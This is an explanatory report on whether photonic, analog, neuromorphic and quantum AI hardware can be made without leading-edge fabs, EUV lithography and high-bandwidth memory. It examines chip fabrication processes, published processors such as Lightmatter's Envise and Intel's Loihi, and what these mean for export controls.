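# Whether alternative AI hardware depends on leading-edge fabs, EUV and HBM

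## The three scarce inputs and the four kinds of alternative hardware

An AI accelerator is a chip, or a package of chips, that specialises in the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). The most capable accelerators of 2026 depend on three inputs that very few companies can supply: leading-edge fabs, the factories that make the newest generation of logic chips; the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines inside those fabs; and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States and some of its allies restrict China's access to all three.

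Photonic, analog, neuromorphic and quantum machines compute differently from ordinary chips, and manufacturers often make them on older or specialty production lines. If these machines could do the work of frontier accelerators, the restrictions would be much less effective. Whether they can depends mostly on manufacturing details, so it helps to first understand how an ordinary chip is made.

### Process nodes and lithography

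A logic chip is a piece of silicon that can hold many billions of transistors (tiny electrical switches) under layers of metal wiring. A process node is a generation of the manufacturing process for these chips. Chipmakers name nodes in nanometres (billionths of a metre), such as 28 nm, 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm. The number was once the length of part of the transistor, but it is now only a label. In a "5 nm" process, for example, the most closely spaced metal wires repeat about every 30 nm. A smaller number still means more transistors in the same area and less energy per operation, which is why AI companies pay for smaller nodes.

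Processes of 28 nm and older, which use flat (planar) transistors, count as mature nodes, and many factories run them. The three companies at the leading edge are TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. TSMC began ramping up its first 3 nm-class process in 2023 and released a refined version in each of the next two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*.

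The nodes differ largely in their lithography, the printing of patterns with light. *Lithography principles*, an introduction by ASML, the Dutch company that dominates this trade, describes the lithography machine as a kind of projector. Light passes through a mask, a plate that holds the pattern for one layer of the chip. Optics shrink the image and focus it on a light-sensitive silicon wafer. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. Other tools etch the printed pattern into the material, and the factory repeats the cycle for each layer.

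How fine a line the projector can print follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML gives as:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest printable feature. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers everything else about the process and has a physical minimum of 0.25. Once engineers have pushed k1 close to that minimum, they can print smaller features only by increasing NA or shortening the wavelength.

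Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose shortest wavelength is 193 nm, gained resolution by raising the numerical aperture. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains that a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion lithography, raised the aperture to 1.35, where without water it could not exceed 1. EUV machines instead shortened the wavelength, to 13.5 nm.

| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Floor from the formula, k1 = 0.25 | Smallest feature according to ASML |
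|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | more than 30 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | 13 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm | 8 nm |

The wavelength drops by a factor of 14, but the printed line shrinks by much less, because EUV optics collect less light. Most materials absorb EUV, so the machine steers the light with extremely smooth mirrors in a vacuum instead of lenses. To make the light, a laser flattens a falling droplet of tin and a stronger pulse then vaporizes it, 50,000 times a second, according to ASML's *Light and lasers*. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* says the company spent more than €6 billion over 17 years on the technology and is still the only supplier. The same page says that EUV prints only the most intricate layers of a leading-edge chip and DUV machines print the rest.

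Factories can also use DUV to make patterns finer than a single exposure can print, by patterning the same layer in several steps. One method splits a dense pattern between two masks, so that the second exposure puts its lines in the gaps left by the first. Another deposits a thin film on both side walls of each printed line and then removes the line, leaving two narrower lines in its place.

In practice, a single immersion exposure can print lines about 40 nm wide with gaps of the same width, so the pattern repeats every 80 nm. Doubling the pattern once reduces the repeat to 40 nm, about what the tightest wiring of a 7 nm process needs. A 5 nm process needs about 30 nm, which takes a second doubling. Burn Lin, a former vice president of TSMC, likewise said that 5 nm production with DUV takes fourfold patterning, and warned that the method is slow and can ruin many chips if the exposures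 are not accurate, Asia Times reported.

TSMC and Intel have both made 7 nm products without EUV, as TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* points out, and Chinese foundries have since made 7 nm and 5 nm-class logic with DUV. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, thinks repeated DUV exposure could reach 5 nm and potentially 3 nm, though with longer production times and probably lower yields (the share of chips that work). EUV therefore mainly reduces the number of manufacturing steps. Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es make this case in *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*. DUV's 193 nm wavelength is so much longer than the features being printed that it needs several masks and many passes, and EUV's 13.5 nm wavelength eliminates a number of them. They work for ASML, which sells EUV machines, but independent accounts agree with them on this.

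DUV machines have slightly more suppliers. ASML and Nikon of Japan dominate lithography as a whole, according to *Breakthroughs or Boasts*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, has begun producing China's own immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The tools need more testing and remain far from matching ASML's. China also has a prototype EUV machine, but it is years away from production.

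### High-bandwidth memory and the package

A processor that multiplies quickly still has to get its numbers from somewhere. The weights of a large language model (the numbers it learned in training) do not fit on the processor itself, so they sit in separate memory, and in a model of the plainest design the processor must read all of them to produce each new fragment of text. Take a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each. An ordinary memory module in a server delivers about 50 gigabytes a second, so one pass through the weights would take 1.4 seconds. Eight stacks of HBM3E, the HBM generation that earned most of the industry's revenue in mid-2026, can do it in about 7 milliseconds. (One pass can serve many users at once, which eases the problem without removing it.)

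HBM is a stack of dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and it is fast because it has many data lines. An HBM3E stack has 1,024, each carrying up to 9.6 billion bits a second, for a total of about 1.2 terabytes a second. The wires on a normal circuit board are much too coarse for so many connections, so the processor and its memory stacks sit side by side, a few millimetres or less apart, on a thin slab with very fine wiring. Assembling chips this way is called advanced packaging. TSMC does most of it for AI chips, Intel and Samsung have their own versions, and the contract packaging firms ASE and Amkor do part of the work.

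A frontier accelerator needs leading-edge logic, HBM and a package that can connect them. Without HBM, the logic spends much of its time waiting for data, and HBM is of little use without the package. An older processor would do fewer operations per watt even with the best memory. The inputs also depend on each other, so a country that lacks one will find the others harder to make. Each HBM stack sits on a base die that links the memory to the processor. Samsung makes the base die of HBM4, the newest generation on sale, on its own 4 nm logic process, according to the Korean news report *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). ASML sells EUV machines for making leading-edge DRAM as well as logic.

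Three companies supply nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of worldwide revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). Their Chinese challenger, CXMT, is already the fourth-largest maker of ordinary DRAM. In October it was preparing limited production of HBM3E, although only 20% to 30% of its chips met specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). CXMT's willingness to go ahead with such low yields suggests that the shortage is severe. A month later, no Chinese maker was yet making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026), though Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer.

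### Four other ways to compute

A **photonic** processor represents a number by the strength of a beam of light or the timing of its wave. The beam runs along a narrow transparent channel (a waveguide) and through a modulator that lets a chosen fraction pass. A beam of strength 0.8 that passes through a modulator set to 0.5 comes out at 0.4, the product of the two. A light detector at the end adds up many such beams. A grid of these parts, called a photonic tensor core, multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix in one pass.

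**Analog in-memory** computing multiplies electrically, inside the memory array. Each cell stores a weight, commonly as a conductance, which measures how easily current flows through the cell. The input is a voltage. By Ohm's law, the current through the cell equals voltage times conductance, so it is the product of the input and the weight. The currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. The main advantage is that the weights never leave the array.

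**Neuromorphic** chips are modeled on the nervous system, with memory spread among many small processing units. The classic design encodes numbers in the timing or frequency of brief pulses called spikes. When a spike arrives, the receiving unit adds a stored weight to a running total, and it sends out a spike once the total passes a threshold. Because a spike is either present or absent, the unit can add the weight without first multiplying it by an input value. Many of these chips are made of ordinary digital transistors.

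A **quantum** computer stores information in qubits, which are physical systems such as superconducting circuits or single atoms. Describing the state of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes. Microwave or laser pulses act as gates, and each gate multiplies the amplitudes by a matrix. Neural networks also rely on matrix multiplication, but measuring the qubits at the end returns only n bits, not the amplitudes. Quantum computers therefore suit particular problems and are not drop-in replacements for accelerators.

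### The bypass argument

Advocates of photonics make the clearest case that such hardware escapes the controls. Their strongest argument is roughly that transistors improve as they shrink, so digital chips need the finest lithography available, but optical circuits don't. The infrared light in a waveguide needs a channel some hundreds of nanometres wide however finely the factory can print, and an old DUV machine can print that in a single exposure. According to CSIS's *Controlling Light*, matrix multiplication, which optical circuits do well, makes up over 90% of the operations when a trained neural network runs. China has plenty of older machines, so on this argument it could build a great deal of AI computing power without buying an EUV machine.

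The president of Sintone, a Beijing firm with plans for a photonic chip production line, claims that China can produce photonic chips at home because their production does not require EUV. CSIS cites Chinese press reports for this claim and adds that the status of the line was unclear. *China positions itself to lead in future technologies like photonic chips*, from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China and has no production line of its own, makes much the same observation. It says that photonic chips use larger feature sizes, that older machinery that is plentiful in China can produce them, and that the techniques often resemble those for lasers and fibre-optic cable, where Chinese industry is already strong. It leaves open whether the chips will fulfil their promise.

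Yichen Shen, the chief executive of the optical computing company Lightelligence, said in 2020 that photonic chips do not depend much on the manufacturing process, so 28 nm electronic chips can be used "to produce the effect of 7 nm electronic chips". This claim is bolder than Sintone's because it concerns the performance of a system and not just the making of a part. However, the system still contains an electronic chip, so whether it needs a leading-edge fab depends on how good that chip has to be.

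CSIS takes the argument seriously but doubts that it will matter soon, because photonic processors handle a narrow range of tasks and need new software, and optical computing may be years or even decades away. Advocates also tend to overlook that older tools can make digital chips, including fairly advanced ones if the exposures are repeated. A photonic or analog machine that doesn't need EUV therefore offers little benefit unless it also beats the digital chips that the same country could make on the same equipment.

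The argument carries over reasonably well to analog arrays, where the memory cell does the multiplying, and to the larger structures of quantum circuits. It carries over badly to digital neuromorphic chips, which gain from smaller transistors like any other digital chip. "Needs no EUV" can therefore be true of a component and settle very little about the machine around it. Four questions, put to every device, keep these things apart:

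1. Can a factory make the core, the part that does the multiplying, on older tools?
2. Can manufacturers make the whole system without the scarce inputs, including its digital logic, data converters, memory and packaging?
3. Does the system deliver useful AI computing at scale, meaning on models that people want to run, with acceptable accuracy, and in large numbers?
4. Does the law reach the device anyway, whatever tools made it?

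Evidence about the core comes from the processes used to make real chips and the physics of device size, while evidence about everything around it comes from measurements of complete systems and records of trade and supply. The same system measurements help show whether the hardware is useful at scale, as do the products companies choose to sell and estimates of how much the factories could produce. The text of the export rules is the evidence for how far the law reaches.

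## Photonic AI processors and the foundry processes they were built on

The wavelength of light limits how small an optical circuit can be. Silicon photonics uses infrared wavelengths of about 1 to 2 micrometres, carried in silicon waveguides 400 to 500 nm wide. Shekhar, Bogaerts and colleagues (2024), in *Roadmapping the next generation of silicon photonics*, expect waveguides to stay about that wide, because their minimum width depends on the wavelength and on the optical contrast between silicon and its surroundings.

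Old DUV machines can easily print a line as wide as the waveguide. A dry machine using 193 nm light has a numerical aperture of up to 0.93. According to *CMOS Scaling for the 5 nm Node and Beyond*, the image is sharp enough to print without special corrections as long as the factor k1 stays above 0.5. At that limit, the Rayleigh criterion gives a minimum feature size of 0.5 × 193 / 0.93, or about 104 nm, which is roughly a quarter of the waveguide's width.

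Silicon photonic parts can be made without leading-edge lithography. *A 25 Gb/s Silicon Photonics Platform* (2012) describes a process at Singapore's Institute of Microelectronics that printed waveguides with 248 nm light on 200 mm wafers and added modulators and light detectors. The laser is the main optical part that silicon cannot supply. Manufacturers make lasers from other semiconductors and attach them, and already produce small ones by the million for data-centre links.

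### What still demands precision

Even a wide waveguide can have rough sidewalls, which scatter light out of it. *Wafer-scale waveguide sidewall roughness scattering loss characterization by image processing* (2025) ranks this scattering among the largest losses in a straight waveguide. The top surface is smoother because it comes from a well-controlled film, while the sidewalls are etched.

Finer lithography only partly solves the problem of rough waveguide walls. Plasma etching roughens them too, as *Measurements and modeling of atomic-scale sidewall roughness and losses* (2021) points out. *High-yield wafer-scale fabrication of ultralow-loss, dispersion-engineered silicon nitride photonic circuits* (2020) describes printing a mould in glass with 248 nm light, reflowing the glass until its walls were smooth, and filling the mould with silicon nitride, another waveguide material. The circuits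 had ultralow losses, even though chipmakers stopped using 248 nm lithography for their finest layers long ago.

Many photonic circuits use a Mach–Zehnder interferometer, which splits a beam between two arms and recombines it. The output depends on how far the two light waves are out of step, so even a small difference in width or thickness between the arms changes the result. *Large-scale silicon photonics switches for AI/ML interconnections* (Suzuki, Konoike and colleagues, 2025) describes an optical switch with 2,048 interferometers, built on the 300 mm pilot line of AIST, a Japanese research institute. The researchers used an immersion DUV machine meant for 45 nm electronics, and they consider its resolution and the uniformity of the wafers particularly important for large circuits.

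The errors still remained. The chip drew 27.3 W, of which 26.0 W went to heaters that corrected the interferometers and only 1.3 W to switching. Only one arm of each interferometer was wired up, and wiring both is expected to reduce the total to about 10 W. The light also lost about a third of its power in every centimetre of waveguide.

Lithography cannot correct some of these errors, because a layer's thickness depends on how the factory deposits and polishes it. On a 200 mm pilot line at imec, the Belgian research centre, a silicon layer meant to be 220 nm thick came out between 205 and 230 nm, according to *A Heterogeneous 200 mm Silicon Nitride Photonics Platform for Visible-to-Near-Infrared Applications* (2026).

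Detectors and modulators are mainly materials problems. Silicon is nearly transparent to the infrared light used in these circuits, which makes it a good waveguide but a poor detector, so foundries grow germanium on the chip to absorb the light. According to *Resonance-enhanced waveguide-coupled silicon-germanium detector* (2016), adding pure germanium to an existing electronic process can change how the transistors behave and lower the yield. The paper's detector avoids this by using the silicon-germanium that a 45 nm process already includes for its transistors.

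Every commercial foundry offers modulators made of doped silicon, which can switch at least 60 billion times a second but lose a good deal of light. Shekhar and colleagues rate their efficiency as mediocre. Lithium niobate loses less light, but lithium contaminates ordinary chip factories, and EUV lithography would not fix either material's drawbacks.

### The lines that make optical chips

Several photonic processes are adapted from old electronic ones, and one experiment used an electronic process almost unchanged. For *Scalable Feedback Stabilization of Quantum Light Sources on a CMOS Chip* (2024), GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, built photonic devices in its ordinary 45 nm process for radio chips. It waived some optional design rules and otherwise treated the order like any other. The team tested more than 20 chips, and in all of them the transistors within 10 micrometres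 of the optics worked normally. The main complication was the insulating layer under the circuits, which was too thin to keep light from leaking into the silicon below, so the team had to remove that silicon afterwards.

The table also covers a GlobalFoundries process that combines photonics with 90 nm transistors, used in *A universal 3D imaging sensor on a silicon photonics platform* (2020). Another entry is the fabrication line of AIM Photonics, an American research consortium, from *Inverse-designed photonics for semiconductor foundries* (2019).

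| Line | What it makes | Wafer | Lithography |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries CMS90WG | Photonics with 90 nm transistors | 300 mm | DUV |
| GlobalFoundries 45RFSOI | 45 nm radio chips, here with photonics | 300 mm | DUV |
| AIM Photonics, US | Photonics with features down to 40 nm | 300 mm | 193 nm immersion |
| AIST, Japan | Photonics on tools for 45 nm electronics | 300 mm | 193 nm immersion |
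| imec, Belgium (iSiPP50G process) | Silicon photonics | 200 mm | 193 nm |
| Institute of Microelectronics, Singapore (2012) | Silicon photonics with germanium detectors | 200 mm | 248 nm |
| CHIPX, Wuxi | Thin-film lithium niobate | 150 mm | Older machines |

Tower Semiconductor's PH18 process belongs to the 180 nm generation, TSMC makes its photonic dies in a 65 nm process, and CUMEC in Chongqing runs a 200 mm line. The Singapore process passed to AMF, which GlobalFoundries bought in 2025. None of these lines needs EUV, but some use immersion DUV machines, and export controls already cover some of those machines. A country with only 248 nm machines could still make photonic chips, but it would have less control over the dimensions of large circuits.

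Because of the contamination problem, thin-film lithium niobate (TFLN) usually gets its own production lines. CHIPX, a photonics centre in Wuxi that belongs to Shanghai Jiao Tong University, announced one in June 2025 with a capacity of 12,000 six-inch wafers a year. MERICS notes that the line has more capacity than similar ones in Europe but is still a research line. Because the wafers are small, a year's output would cover the same area as 3,000 of the 300 mm wafers that large chip factories use. In Germany, the start-up Q.ANT makes TFLN processors with the Stuttgart institute IMS CHIPS on a line converted from ordinary silicon chip production.

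*120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* (Lin, Shastri and colleagues, 2024) describes a TFLN chip that performs multiplication and was patterned with ordinary optical lithography. The chip had two modulators in a row, one for the input and one for the weight, and a detector circuit that added up the products as they arrived. It multiplied lists of 131,072 numbers with an error equivalent to about 6 bits of precision. A network that used the chip for its multiplications classified 91.8% of 500 handwritten digits correctly, compared with 92% on an ordinary processor.

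It performed 120 billion operations a second, or 0.12 TOPS, and a laboratory signal generator had to supply the data. Lin and colleagues calculate that a version with 64 input channels and 64 weight modulators could reach 491 TOPS, but they have not built it.

### Printing without DUV

In June 2026 the Hangzhou start-up Prinano said it had done without DUV as well. Its machine uses nanoimprint lithography, which presses a patterned template into a soft layer on the wafer like a stamp. The company said it had validated mass production of photonic chips on 200 mm wafers with a customer, Shenzhen Litra Technology, at about a tenth of the cost of DUV (Liu, 2026, *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*). The chips are for optical communication, sensing and lidar (laser ranging), not for AI processors.

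Nanoimprint lithography is sensible for photonics because photonic chips often have fewer than ten layers, and one stamp can carry both the fine and the coarse structures. An advanced logic chip has dozens of layers that must line up to within nanometres, which is difficult to do with a stamp. But the stamp touches every wafer, so it wears out and collects residue, and nobody can yet predict how long one will last, according to 虎嗅网's *深圳光芯片公司接收国产纳米压印设备 单片成本仅为DUV十分之一* (2026). The same article says Litra had just received the machine and was preparing to use it in place of an imported one, so mass production was still some way off.

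凤凰网's *完全绕开ASML深紫外光刻路线！国产真空气压式晶圆级纳米压印光刻机成本降至DUV 1/10* (2026) points out that Prinano has published no yields, shipments, customer orders or independent tests. It also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that any saving depends on throughput, defects and the cost of making templates. Until Prinano releases such figures, the tenfold saving is only the seller's claim. The saving would also matter little for the bypass argument unless China lost access to DUV machines, because photonic chips did not need EUV in the first place.

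### The two processors of April 2025

Most photonic processors have been laboratory demonstrations with a few dozen or a few hundred parts. In April 2025, *Nature* published papers on two much larger ones, from Lightmatter and Lightelligence. Both teams made their optical and electronic chips with standard chip-manufacturing techniques, according to *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025).

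Lightmatter's Envise processor has four photonic tensor cores, each measuring 14 by 25 mm and built for a 128 × 128 matrix. The package holds six chips, including the control dies, which use a 12 nm process. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports that the processor has about 50 billion transistors and a million photonic components, and runs at 65.5 TOPS on 78 W of electrical power and 1.6 W of optical power. One pass through all four cores takes 4 × 128 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 operations, so 65.5 TOPS means 500 million passes a second.

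That comes to about 0.8 TOPS per watt. The figure has also been misprinted as "65.5 TOPS/W", which overstates the machine's efficiency by a factor of about 80.

Envise ran the image classifier ResNet, the language model BERT, and a program that learns to play Atari games. It also generated imitation Shakespeare and sorted film reviews. Numbers inside a network vary widely in size, so Lightmatter gave each block of numbers a shared scale factor and amplified the analog results before converting them back to digital form. The company says the networks ran without retraining and came close to the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic.

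How close Envise comes to digital accuracy depends on the task. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reached 97.8% of the digital accuracy with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. Liu, Hua and their three colleagues all work for Lightelligence, a rival company, so they had no reason to exaggerate the result. heise's *First light processors operate AI efficiently* gives a lower figure of 90% for image classification and just under 30% for answering questions in natural language. If that is right, "near-digital" describes the image results but not the language results, and most AI computing power now goes into language. BERT is also tiny by current standards, with at most about 340 million weights.

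heise also quotes an outside expert, Mario Chemnitz of the University of Jena, who calculated that the processor is three times as fast as Nvidia's A100, an AI accelerator from 2020, and ten times as energy-efficient. This seems to rest on the A100's rate for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 19.5 trillion operations a second. Neural networks seldom run that way. In the 16-bit formats they commonly use, Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion, nearly five times the speed of Envise, for a similar amount of energy per operation.

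TSMC made the A100 in a 7 nm process without EUV, and the chip has 54 billion transistors, only slightly more than Envise. So a digital chip that also needed no EUV was already well ahead of Envise five years earlier, though the A100 did need HBM and a finer process than 12 nm. Chemnitz himself thought the accuracy was still inadequate and said that Lightmatter had disclosed too little for a conclusive judgement.

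**Lightelligence's processor**, PACE, is smaller, with a 64 × 64 array, more than 16,000 photonic components and a 28 nm control chip. It accepts only zeros and ones as inputs and encodes them as dark or light. After each optical multiplication, the electronics compare every sum with a threshold to produce 64 new zeros and ones, which are fed back in as inputs until the answer stops changing. Each pass takes about 3 nanoseconds, and Liu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 7.61 bits.

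The main demonstration was on Ising problems, in which many two-way choices affect one another and the machine searches for the best combination. An example is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Liu and colleagues report that PACE solved such problems about a hundred times faster than commercial GPUs (graphics processors, the usual AI accelerators), while Dumé reports that it was up to 500 times faster.

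This speed on Ising problems doesn't carry over to AI. An Ising problem of this size fits inside the array and the signal passes through it many times, so a short delay per pass is what matters. Lightelligence also deliberately tuned the system's noise, because random disturbances help a search escape a poor solution, but the same noise would make a neural network's answers worse. At its top clock rate of 1 GHz, the array performs about 8 trillion operations a second, with one-bit inputs.

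PACE is also a partial test of a 2020 statement by Yichen Shen, Lightelligence's chief executive, about 28 nm chips producing the effect of 7 nm ones. The company built a working photonic processor around a 28 nm chip, and it was much faster than GPUs made on finer processes for one family of problems. PACE provides no evidence of a similar advantage for the matrix arithmetic of a large neural network.

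### A computer made of camera and display parts

Microsoft's analog optical computer, described in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025), sends light through open space instead of a photonic chip, so it has no waveguides to print. Sixteen tiny LEDs represent the input by their brightness. Lenses spread the light over a spatial light modulator, a panel of pixels like those in a projector, and each pixel multiplies the light by a weight. Other lenses gather the light onto 16 detectors, which add up the products. Analog circuits apply the remaining operations and send the result back to the LEDs, about once every 20 nanoseconds, until the output stops changing.

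The parts come from industries with plenty of capacity. Parmigiani and Chu (2024), who work on the project, said the detector is the same kind of sensor used in smartphone cameras. The modulator could in theory do four million multiplications at once.

The actual machine does 256, which works out at about 0.03 TOPS, some 2,500 times less than Envise. It recognized handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and its labels matched those of a digital simulation of the machine for 99.8% of the images. But a conventional computer first had to condense each image to 16 numbers, which took 12,544 weights, about 50 times as many as the optical part held. Kalinin and colleagues project 500 TOPS per watt for a future version, more than 100 times the efficiency of leading GPUs. The design suits only networks that repeat the same calculation until the answer settles, and most large language models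 don't work that way. The parts are easy to obtain, but nobody has yet shown that a machine built from them can deliver much computing power.

### The electronic half

For the optical die, the manufacturing record answers the first of the four questions: a factory can make the core on older tools. The two *Nature* processors go a little further. TSMC and Chinese foundries have made 7 nm chips without EUV, so a 12 nm or 28 nm control chip doesn't need it either, and either package could come entirely from DUV lines. (A 12 nm process is nevertheless too new to count as mature.)

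There is much less published evidence about the whole system. Lightmatter's server holds up to eight photonic processors, plus two Intel Xeon processors that run the rest of the program. The process nodes used for the photonic package don't show what the Xeons or the memory require. The process used to build a slow machine also doesn't show what a competitive one would need.

A photonic AI processor would likely need better electronics. Photons don't interact with one another, which makes them good at carrying information but bad at switching, so every optical switch needs an electronic one to control it. Shekhar and colleagues say that transistors outnumber optical components by orders of magnitude in large photonic systems. Envise has about 50,000 transistors per photonic component, and Lightmatter had to stabilize each photonic component with dedicated circuits.

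Putting the transistors on the optical die doesn't solve the problem, because the fastest process that combines the two is a 45 nm one, whose transistors are several generations slower than modern ones. Shekhar and colleagues conclude that a system with fast data converters or heavy signal processing needs a second, more advanced chip. They doubt that photonics will move onto finer electronic processes soon, because bonding two chips is easier. GlobalFoundries' *Silicon photonics* already describes that arrangement for data-centre links, with the company making the optical chip on its older lines and joining it to electronic chips from "single-digit advanced nodes".

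## Neuromorphic chips and their process nodes

Unlike photonic processors, most neuromorphic chips are fully digital, so a foundry that can make one part of the chip can make the rest. Chips whose circuits benefit more from smaller transistors lose more on an older node.

### The manufacturing record

In the table, a neuron is a unit that adds up incoming spikes, and a synapse is a weighted connection between two neurons. The years are those of the published designs.

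| Chip | Designer, year | Foundry and node | Die area | Transistors | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker | Manchester, 2013 | UMC, 130 nm | 102 mm² | 100 million | 16,000 | Set by software |
| TrueNorth | IBM, 2014 | Samsung, 28 nm | 430 mm² | 5.4 billion | 1 million | 256 million |
| Loihi | Intel, 2018 | Intel, 14 nm | 60 mm² | 2.1 billion | 128,000 | 128 million |
| Tianjic | Tsinghua, 2019 | UMC, 28 nm | 14 mm² | – | 40,000 | 10 million |
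| Loihi 2 | Intel, 2021 | Intel 4 | 31 mm² | 2.3 billion | 1 million | 120 million |
| BrainScaleS-2 | Heidelberg, 2022 | TSMC, 65 nm | – | – | 512 | 131,072 |
| Darwin3 | Zhejiang, 2023 | GlobalFoundries, 22 nm | 359 mm² | – | 2.35 million | Varies with the network |
| SpiNNaker2 | Dresden and Manchester, 2026 | GlobalFoundries, 22 nm | 102 mm² | – | 150,000 | Set by software |

The Loihi figures come from Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2*, and the Darwin3 figures come from its design paper, *Darwin3* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2023). *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes both SpiNNaker chips. It also mistakenly lists Loihi 2 at 60 mm², the size of the first Loihi.

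Only Loihi 2 needed EUV. Intel made it on a preproduction version of Intel 4, which The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes The Neuromorphic AI Envelope With Hala Point "Supercomputer"* identifies as an EUV process. Four of the other chips were made on mature nodes. Darwin3 and SpiNNaker2 use a 22 nm process, which is slightly newer than the 28 nm cut-off for mature nodes but still has planar transistors. Darwin3 was designed in China but uses an American company's process, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese fabs can do.

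The newest machines mostly reuse these chips. *DarwinWafer* (2025), for example, describes a wafer-scale system assembled from Darwin3 dies.

### Why digital neurons benefit from smaller transistors

On a digital neuromorphic chip, a neuron is mostly a set of stored numbers. One small arithmetic circuit updates many neurons in turn, up to 4,096 per core on Darwin3. The numbers are kept in SRAM, memory that usually uses six transistors per bit. Unlike DRAM, SRAM needs no special manufacturing steps, so designers can put it in every core, beside the arithmetic circuit. (Some research groups use memristors, resistors that can store a value, but none of the chips in the table does.) The number of neurons that fit in a square millimetre therefore depends largely on the size of the SRAM cells.

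A finer node also reduces energy use. Switching a wire on and off takes roughly C × V² of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the voltage. The wires between memory and arithmetic are shorter on a finer node, which reduces C, and the transistors can often run at a lower voltage.

The two SpiNNaker chips show the effect of a newer process node fairly well because they have the same area and basic design. Between 130 nm and 22 nm, the number of cores rose from 18 to 152, the SRAM from 1.8 to 19.8 megabytes, and the number of neurons from 16,000 to 150,000. Ma and colleagues list the energy per synaptic event as 11.3 nanojoules for the old chip and 10 picojoules for a small test version of the new one, a more than thousandfold reduction. The drop from 1.2 to 0.5 volts accounts for a factor of about six. The rest comes from shorter wires and better circuits, but the published figures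 don't separate the two.

Comparisons between different designs are much less reliable. TrueNorth has about 2,400 neurons per square millimetre at 28 nm, Loihi has 2,100 at 14 nm, and Darwin3 has 6,600 at 22 nm. The neurons aren't equivalent, because TrueNorth's synapses store a single bit and Loihi's store up to nine. The benefit of a finer node is also limited because SRAM has recently shrunk more slowly than logic. TSMC's N3E process, for example, has the same SRAM cell size as its older 5 nm process.

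### From Loihi to Loihi 2

Intel kept the same base architecture when it moved Loihi from 14 nm to Intel 4. The densities below follow from the company's figures.

| | Loihi (14 nm) | Loihi 2 (Intel 4) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of one core | 0.41 mm² | 0.21 mm² | Half |
| Transistors per mm² | 35 million | 74 million | 2.1 times |
| Core memory per mm² | 507 KB | 914 KB | 1.8 times |
| Synapses per mm² | 2.1 million | 3.9 million | 1.8 times |
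| Maximum neurons per chip | 128,000 | 1 million | 8 times |
| Maximum neurons per mm² | 2,100 | 32,000 | 15 times |

Most of the large gain in the last row comes from the chip's design rather than the node. Transistors, memory and synapses all became about twice as dense. The remaining factor of seven or eight comes from a change in how Loihi 2 uses its memory, which a designer could also make at 28 nm. The first Loihi gave every neuron a fixed 24 bytes and kept separate memories for separate purposes. Loihi 2 lets software divide a shared pool, so a simple neuron can take up much less space, and Intel says the most common type needs a quarter of the memory it did before.

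A twofold gain is still useful, especially for a chip that stores all its weights on board. Neither Loihi nor Loihi 2 has external DRAM, so a larger network always needs more chips. Intel concluded that the technology would be economically viable only if the chips became much denser.

### The case for older nodes

Some neuromorphic chips use analog neurons, in which a capacitor holds the running total of the neuron's inputs as electric charge and the transistors around it imitate a nerve cell. These circuits gain much less from a finer node than digital circuits do, because a capacitor needs a certain area to hold a given charge and small transistors differ more from one another than large ones.

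The first generation of BrainScaleS, an analog neuromorphic system from Heidelberg, used a 180 nm process and had up to 512 neurons per chip, according to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019). The second generation moved to 65 nm and also has 512. The team changed nodes for the sake of the digital circuits. *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) explains that at 180 nm, the logic for flexible learning rules would have taken too much area from the neurons and synapses. At 65 nm there was room for a small processor to run those rules. So even an analog design had a reason to leave the older node, though 65 nm is still very mature.

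Analog chips can also use very little energy. Ma and colleagues list 0.417 picojoules per synaptic event for DYNAPs, a 180 nm chip with analog neurons, compared with a simulated 23.6 for Loihi, a 14 nm chip. But Neurogrid, another 180 nm chip with analog neurons, uses 941 picojoules, so analog circuits don't guarantee efficiency. DYNAPs also has only 1,024 neurons on 44 mm² of silicon, about a ninetieth of Loihi's neuron density.

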